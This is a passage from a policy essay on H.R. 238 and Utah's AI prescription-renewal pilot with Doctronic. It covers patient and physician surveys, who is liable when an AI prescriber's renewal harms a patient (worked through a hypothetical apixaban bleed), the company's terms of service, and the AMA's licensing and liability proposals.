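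On who should decide, Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the Department of Commerce redraws the boundaries between professions "all the time" and that this is its "core expertise". That fairly describes a licensing agency's job, but judging whether a patient on a blood thinner can safely go without a doctor's review takes medical knowledge. The State made its first agreement before the medical board had a real chance to contribute.

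### What patients and doctors think

Opinion surveys mostly cover AI in treatment generally, and the answers depend heavily on whether the question mentions a human check. In a Gallup survey reported by Vaidya (2026) in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, over half of US adults said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. Gallup also found that patients are more open to this than providers assume.

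The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60 percent were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30 percent were comfortable. About three in ten thought AI could improve access to care. An online summary with the same title (Pasquini, 2026) adds that 47 percent expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10 percent expected AI to improve it.

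Pew also asked whether people would want to be told if AI was used to "order prescription refills from a pharmacy", and 64 percent said yes, while 25 percent said they did not need to know (Pew Research Center, 2026). For explaining laboratory results, 80 percent wanted to be told. Many respondents may have seen ordering a refill as an administrative task, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would let an AI decide to refill a prescription.

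The survey question closest to AI prescribing is in Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026). Verasight asked 1,000 US adults from 1 to 4 May which tasks they would "only trust a human healthcare provider" to do, rather than an AI agent. Nearly 63 percent chose adjusting their medicines, and 53 percent chose telling them whether a medicine is necessary, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Renewing a prescription involves judging whether the medicine is necessary, but Utah's renewal pilots forbid adjustments. People who left a task unticked did not necessarily want an AI to do it, because the question did not offer that choice.

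Doctors are more positive about AI as an assistant. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* collected responses from 1,692 physicians in January and February. More than 80 percent used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries, and over three-quarters said it helped them care for patients. Their greatest concerns were privacy and the patient-physician relationship, and many preferred patients to avoid AI for tasks requiring clinical judgement. Deciding whether to renew a blood thinner is such a task, so support for AI in the clinic does not imply support for H.R. 238.

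*What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) reports a LinkedIn poll on when the FDA might allow AI to prescribe without human intervention. Of the 348 people who answered, 36 percent said never and 34 percent said within two to five years. The respondents were followers of a writer on medical technology, and their forecasts don't show whether they support the idea. It would be more useful to ask people who have recently run out of a regular drug whether they would rather have an AI renewal today or a doctor's appointment in three weeks.

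## Who answers when a prescription causes harm

H.R. 238 would let an AI prescribe drugs, but it does not name anyone who must compensate an injured patient or account for the mistake. State law holds human prescribers responsible through malpractice claims and licensing. A patient harmed by an AI prescriber would depend on the state statute that authorized it, the company's contract terms, and courts with little experience of such cases.

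### What a medical licence does after a mistake

If a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient known to be allergic to it, the patient can sue for malpractice, and the doctor's insurer normally pays if the claim succeeds. The patient can also complain to the state's licensing authorities, who can question the doctor, require more training, restrict what the doctor prescribes, or suspend or revoke the licence. Malpractice payments and serious disciplinary actions go into the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals must check before they let a doctor treat patients.

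Much of this works because doctors can lose their careers. Software has no career to lose, so any deterrent has to reach the company behind it. The table compares the positions of a doctor, of Doctronic under the agreement that the Utah Department of Commerce published, and of an AI prescriber under H.R. 238 if a State added no rules of its own.

| After a mistake | Human doctor | Doctronic's AI in Utah | AI prescriber under H.R. 238 alone |
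|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Malpractice claim, usually insured | Patient can sue the company, but the agreement does not require malpractice insurance | No rule in the bill |
| Discipline | Licensing authorities can question, restrict or suspend the doctor | State can demand a plan to fix a breach of the agreement | No rule in the bill |
| Removal | Loss of licence | State can end the agreement at any time | State repeals its statute, or the FDA withdraws its authorization |
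| Record of past harm | National Practitioner Data Bank | Company reports known harm, complaints and lawsuits to the State | No rule in the bill |

Removing an AI prescriber could disrupt far more care than suspending a doctor. If thousands of people relied on the service, they could all lose their source of renewals on the same day, so a regulator might hesitate to remove it. But a company can correct a fault for every patient at once, while disciplining one careless doctor does little to change how others prescribe.

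A doctor's record follows them to a new job, but a company that has harmed patients could close and sell its software. Doctronic would need the State's written consent to transfer its permission to a buyer. H.R. 238, however, gives prescriber status to the technology, so a new owner might acquire that status with the software.

### Malpractice and product liability

Malpractice is care that falls below the standard of a reasonably careful professional in the same field. The patient must show that the professional owed them a duty of care, failed to meet that standard, and injured them as a result. Another professional usually has to testify about what a careful colleague would have done.

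In a product liability claim, the patient must show that the product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or an inadequate warning, and that the defect caused the injury. For some kinds of defect, the patient does not have to prove that the company was careless.

Even if the bill made an AI a practitioner, a patient harmed by its prescription could not sue it, because software is not a legal person and owns nothing. The patient would have to sue the company or a human. The bill's definition also applies only within section 503(b), so an AI could be a practitioner for the purpose of filling a prescription without being one in a patient's lawsuit.

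State malpractice statutes typically list the professionals and institutions they cover, and an AI company may not be among them. The patient could still sue the company for ordinary negligence. Some companies might want to be on the list, because many states cap malpractice damages or give patients less time to sue.

A court would also have to decide what counts as careful prescribing by an AI. The obvious comparison is with a careful doctor, but Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include the use of AI. A doctor who renewed a risky drug without an AI check could then be considered careless.

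Product liability is hard to apply because courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, and a decision about one patient's drug looks more like a service. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from an insurance programme for nurses, also points out that it is difficult to show that a defect caused a wrong answer when nobody can see how a model works.

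In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic promises to log every decision point in the system, which would help an injured patient. But the agreement exempts the AI from a telehealth rule on creating, keeping and providing each patient's medical records, so a patient might have to sue to see the log.

#### How FDA review could limit lawsuits

The FDA route a company uses to meet the bill's second condition could affect patients' right to sue it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the most demanding route, blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Devices cleared under section 510(k) usually get no such protection, so a patient harmed by an AI with premarket approval could have fewer claims against its maker than a patient harmed by a 510(k)-cleared AI.

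That patient might try to sue over the prescription instead of the device. No court has had to decide whether this would work when the device is also the prescriber.

#### The defence that a doctor decided

Makers of clinical software can also argue that a doctor made the final decision. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a tool that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

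This defence would be much weaker for an AI that prescribes in its own right, since no doctor would have made the decision. H.R. 238 could help injured patients in this respect. In Utah's pilots, every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, so a company could still try to blame the physician.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. If he is right, results like the one in Alabama may become less common, even when a doctor is involved.

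### A blood thinner and a bleed

Suppose Doctronic's pilot has reached its second phase, in which the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy before a doctor reads them. A man in Utah takes the full dose of apixaban to prevent a stroke caused by an irregular heartbeat. He has just turned 80, and a recent blood test showed that his kidneys are failing. According to the drug's label, someone his age with that test result should take half the dose.

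He tells the AI that he had a blood test but doesn't know the result. He forgets to mention the ibuprofen he takes for his knee. The AI renews the full dose for 90 days, and three weeks later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

#### The company

The man's best claim is against Doctronic. The system had verified his identity and could have determined his age, and he had told it about a test result that it did not have. A careful clinician would have obtained the result before renewing the drug.

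The May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would help him, because its proposed safeguards for apixaban include current laboratory results and a question about drugs such as ibuprofen. If the company had adopted neither safeguard, his lawyer could present the memorandum as evidence of what a careful service would do. The company could reply that the safeguards were only proposals, and that a busy clinic might have approved the same refill without checking.

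He would also have to prove that the renewal caused the bleed. Apixaban causes some bleeding even at the correct dose, and ibuprofen adds to the risk. NSO's slides add that if patients do better overall when clinicians use AI, a court has to ask whether this patient would have avoided injury without it.

His silence about the ibuprofen could reduce his damages. In Utah, an injured person's compensation falls in proportion to their own fault, and they recover nothing if they were at least half to blame. He could answer that many people don't think of ibuprofen as a medicine worth mentioning, and that a good interview would have included a question about it by name.

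In Utah, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Doctronic would have a reason to blame the named physician, the pharmacist and any outside supplier of its AI model. If a jury assigned 30 percent of the fault to a supplier that the man could not sue successfully, he would lose that part of his compensation.

#### The named physician

The doctor named on the prescription has never met the patient and has not yet read his file. Utah has promised not to enforce its licensing rules against named prescribers, which protects the doctor's licence, but the patient can still sue the doctor for damages.

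To win, he would have to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care. The doctor's name on the prescription is good evidence of one, as is the State's position that physicians approve these renewals directly or through a protocol. The doctor could reply that signing up to a State-approved protocol is not the same as agreeing to treat him. A court might well see merit in both arguments.

Oddly, the doctor's protection from discipline also applies only if the doctor "does not interact directly with a patient or other health care provider". If the doctor read the file the next morning, noticed the missing result, and called the man or his pharmacist, that call would end the protection on a literal reading. The State would be unlikely to punish a doctor for calling, but it should rewrite the clause because it discourages such calls.

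The agreement also contains a smaller drafting mistake. Its list of waived rules places the section on physicians' unprofessional conduct in title 59 of the Utah Code, which covers taxes, but the link beside it leads to the correct section in title 58. A court would almost certainly correct the error.

#### The pharmacist

The agreement does not protect the pharmacist, who does not work for Doctronic. Courts generally hold pharmacists responsible for supplying the wrong drug or missing an obvious danger, but are less willing to expect them to question a normal-looking dose. The man's dose looked normal and matched his earlier prescriptions.

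The man's claim would be stronger if the pharmacy's records showed a prescription for high-strength ibuprofen. The pharmacist also knew from the renewal's label that it came from an AI, and could have passed it to a Doctronic physician. The label is meant as a safeguard, but the man's lawyer could use it to argue that the pharmacist should have taken extra care.

The protection that H.R. 238 would give pharmacies against misbranding charges would not stop the man from suing this one for negligence.

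#### The drug's maker and the State

The maker of apixaban would probably argue that it had warned prescribers about failing kidneys. In most states, a drug company meets its duty to warn by informing the prescriber, who is expected to advise the patient. It is unclear whether a warning that only software receives would be enough. If courts decided it was not, drug companies might have to warn patients directly when AI prescribes the drug.

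Doctronic has agreed to cover any losses that the AI office and the licensing division suffer because of the company's work in the pilot, so it would end up paying for a successful claim against either agency. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" but sets no amount. The company may carry malpractice insurance anyway, but if it had none and ran out of money, the man would have to seek compensation from a doctor and a pharmacist who were less to blame.

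### Doctronic's terms of service

The agreement with Utah does not take away any legal remedy from an injured patient, but it does not stop Doctronic from limiting those remedies in a contract with the patient. The company's terms of service limited them.

The AI office reviewed those terms for its May memorandum and found a clause in which the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In the same paragraph, the company denied that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship and rejected liability for harm from delayed care or from misunderstanding the AI's output.

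The terms also capped damages for each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At the $4 per renewal that Doctronic charged in January, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The man in the example could face a hospital bill of tens of thousands of dollars.

These terms fit badly with the Doctronic executives' position, reported by the Associated Press, that their AI is part of the state-regulated practice of medicine. A company that wants the law to treat it as a medical practice should also accept malpractice claims.

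The AI office reached a similar view. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed three changes:

- Delete the malpractice clause and put nothing in its place.
- Stop denying a doctor–patient relationship when the AI handles a renewal.
- Exclude claims about the pilot's renewals from the damages cap.

The office also recommended comparable changes to related disclaimers elsewhere in the terms. The memorandum did not change the contract, and it is not publicly clear whether Doctronic has made any of these changes or whether the State has added them to the agreement.

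Courts might not enforce even the original terms. Judges have often refused to enforce contracts in which patients give up malpractice claims before treatment, partly because a person who needs care cannot easily bargain. But the terms could still do harm, because an injured patient who reads them may never call a lawyer. The State approved the pilot before dealing with this problem, and should have required the changes before the first renewal.

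### The American Medical Association's two papers

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, published two papers on these questions. The first, dated 13 October, is a framework for governing AI that takes on clinical functions. According to Nonalgorithmic, its main principle is that an AI must have evidence behind it before it gains clinical authority and must keep performing well to retain it.

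The AMA calls this permission "licensure", which it defines in a footnote as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", as distinct from a licence to practise medicine. Renewing thyroid tablets for stable adults could be one such capacity. The company would have to produce evidence for that task and keep showing that its system performed it well.

The AMA's liability paper followed on 29 October. It would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. Developers would answer for the AI they design and build, healthcare organizations for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

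*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA thinks physicians should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the system is outside their control. The AMA also criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). These clauses make one party to a contract cover the other's legal losses, so a vendor with a strong bargaining position could use one to make a clinic pay for the vendor's mistakes.

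In the apixaban case, the AMA's test would place most of the responsibility on Doctronic, which built the AI and offered it to patients. The physician named on the prescription had no information about the patient and no chance to stop the renewal, and so would bear little or no responsibility. That seems fair to the physician, but it means the name would give the patient almost no protection, even though he might reasonably think a doctor had taken responsibility for his care.

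#### The November policies

Bettelheim reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organization requires the use of an AI product that then causes a harmful error, the AMA wants that organization or the vendor to be responsible.

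The proposed shield could conflict with the October paper. A doctor might use a product exactly as intended and still miss a mistake that a careful colleague would have caught. The doctor would be liable for that failure of judgement under the October test, but a broadly written shield could protect the doctor from liability. The insurance requirement is therefore essential, because without it a patient could lose the claim against the doctor and the company might be unable to pay.

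The AMA represents doctors, so it unsurprisingly wants to move liability elsewhere. Hospitals and device makers have similar interests. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the FDA to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

The AMA also adopted a policy, which it explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. Some members had sought a stricter policy in March through the AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), which asked the association to draft model laws barring AI from replacing physicians in prescribing. Such laws would rule out autonomous prescribing, whereas the October framework appears to leave room for it if the evidence is good enough.

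### Licensing a task or licensing a company

The AMA would have regulators authorize an AI system for a particular task, while the Cicero Institute's model act would license a company as a healthcare provider.

The best argument for licensing AI prescribers separately for each task is that evidence of their safety usually applies only to the task tested. Safely renewing 10,000 prescriptions for allergy tablets is very little evidence that a system can handle apixaban, a blood thinner. A doctor's licence can be broad because medical school and years of supervised practice test a wide range of skills, and because doctors can usually recognize when a case is beyond them. Nobody has shown that an AI prescriber can reliably recognize its own limits. Separate licences would also let a regulator withdraw permission for blood thinners after a run of bleeds without stopping the renewal of blood-pressure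 tablets.

This approach also fits H.R. 238 well, because the bill requires a State to authorize the technology to prescribe "the drug involved". But permission for a task does not by itself give an injured patient anyone to sue. The AMA's liability paper fills that gap with a test based on who knew what and who could have acted, but the patient might need years of litigation to establish those facts.

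Licensing a company deals with that problem directly. Under the Cicero act, the company would owe its patients a doctor's duty of care and would have to carry insurance. It could not deny the doctor-patient relationship in its terms of service, as Doctronic did. Patients would not have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the interview or the drug list before choosing a defendant. The idea has precedent, since states already license hospitals and pharmacies as organizations.

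Nonalgorithmic raises the objection that a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, while a company's licence leaves the decision to software. This is a real loss, although a doctor's explanation may not accurately reflect what they were thinking months earlier, and a complete log could be more reliable. A more practical concern is that the act's cap on some damages and its protection for medical directors would reduce what patients gain from having a clear defendant.

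A State could combine these approaches by authorizing an AI to prescribe a short list of drugs and requiring one licensed, insured company to accept responsibility for every prescription. The company could not waive that responsibility by contract. The man with the bleeding stomach would then know whom to sue, and the State could remove apixaban from the list while it investigated.
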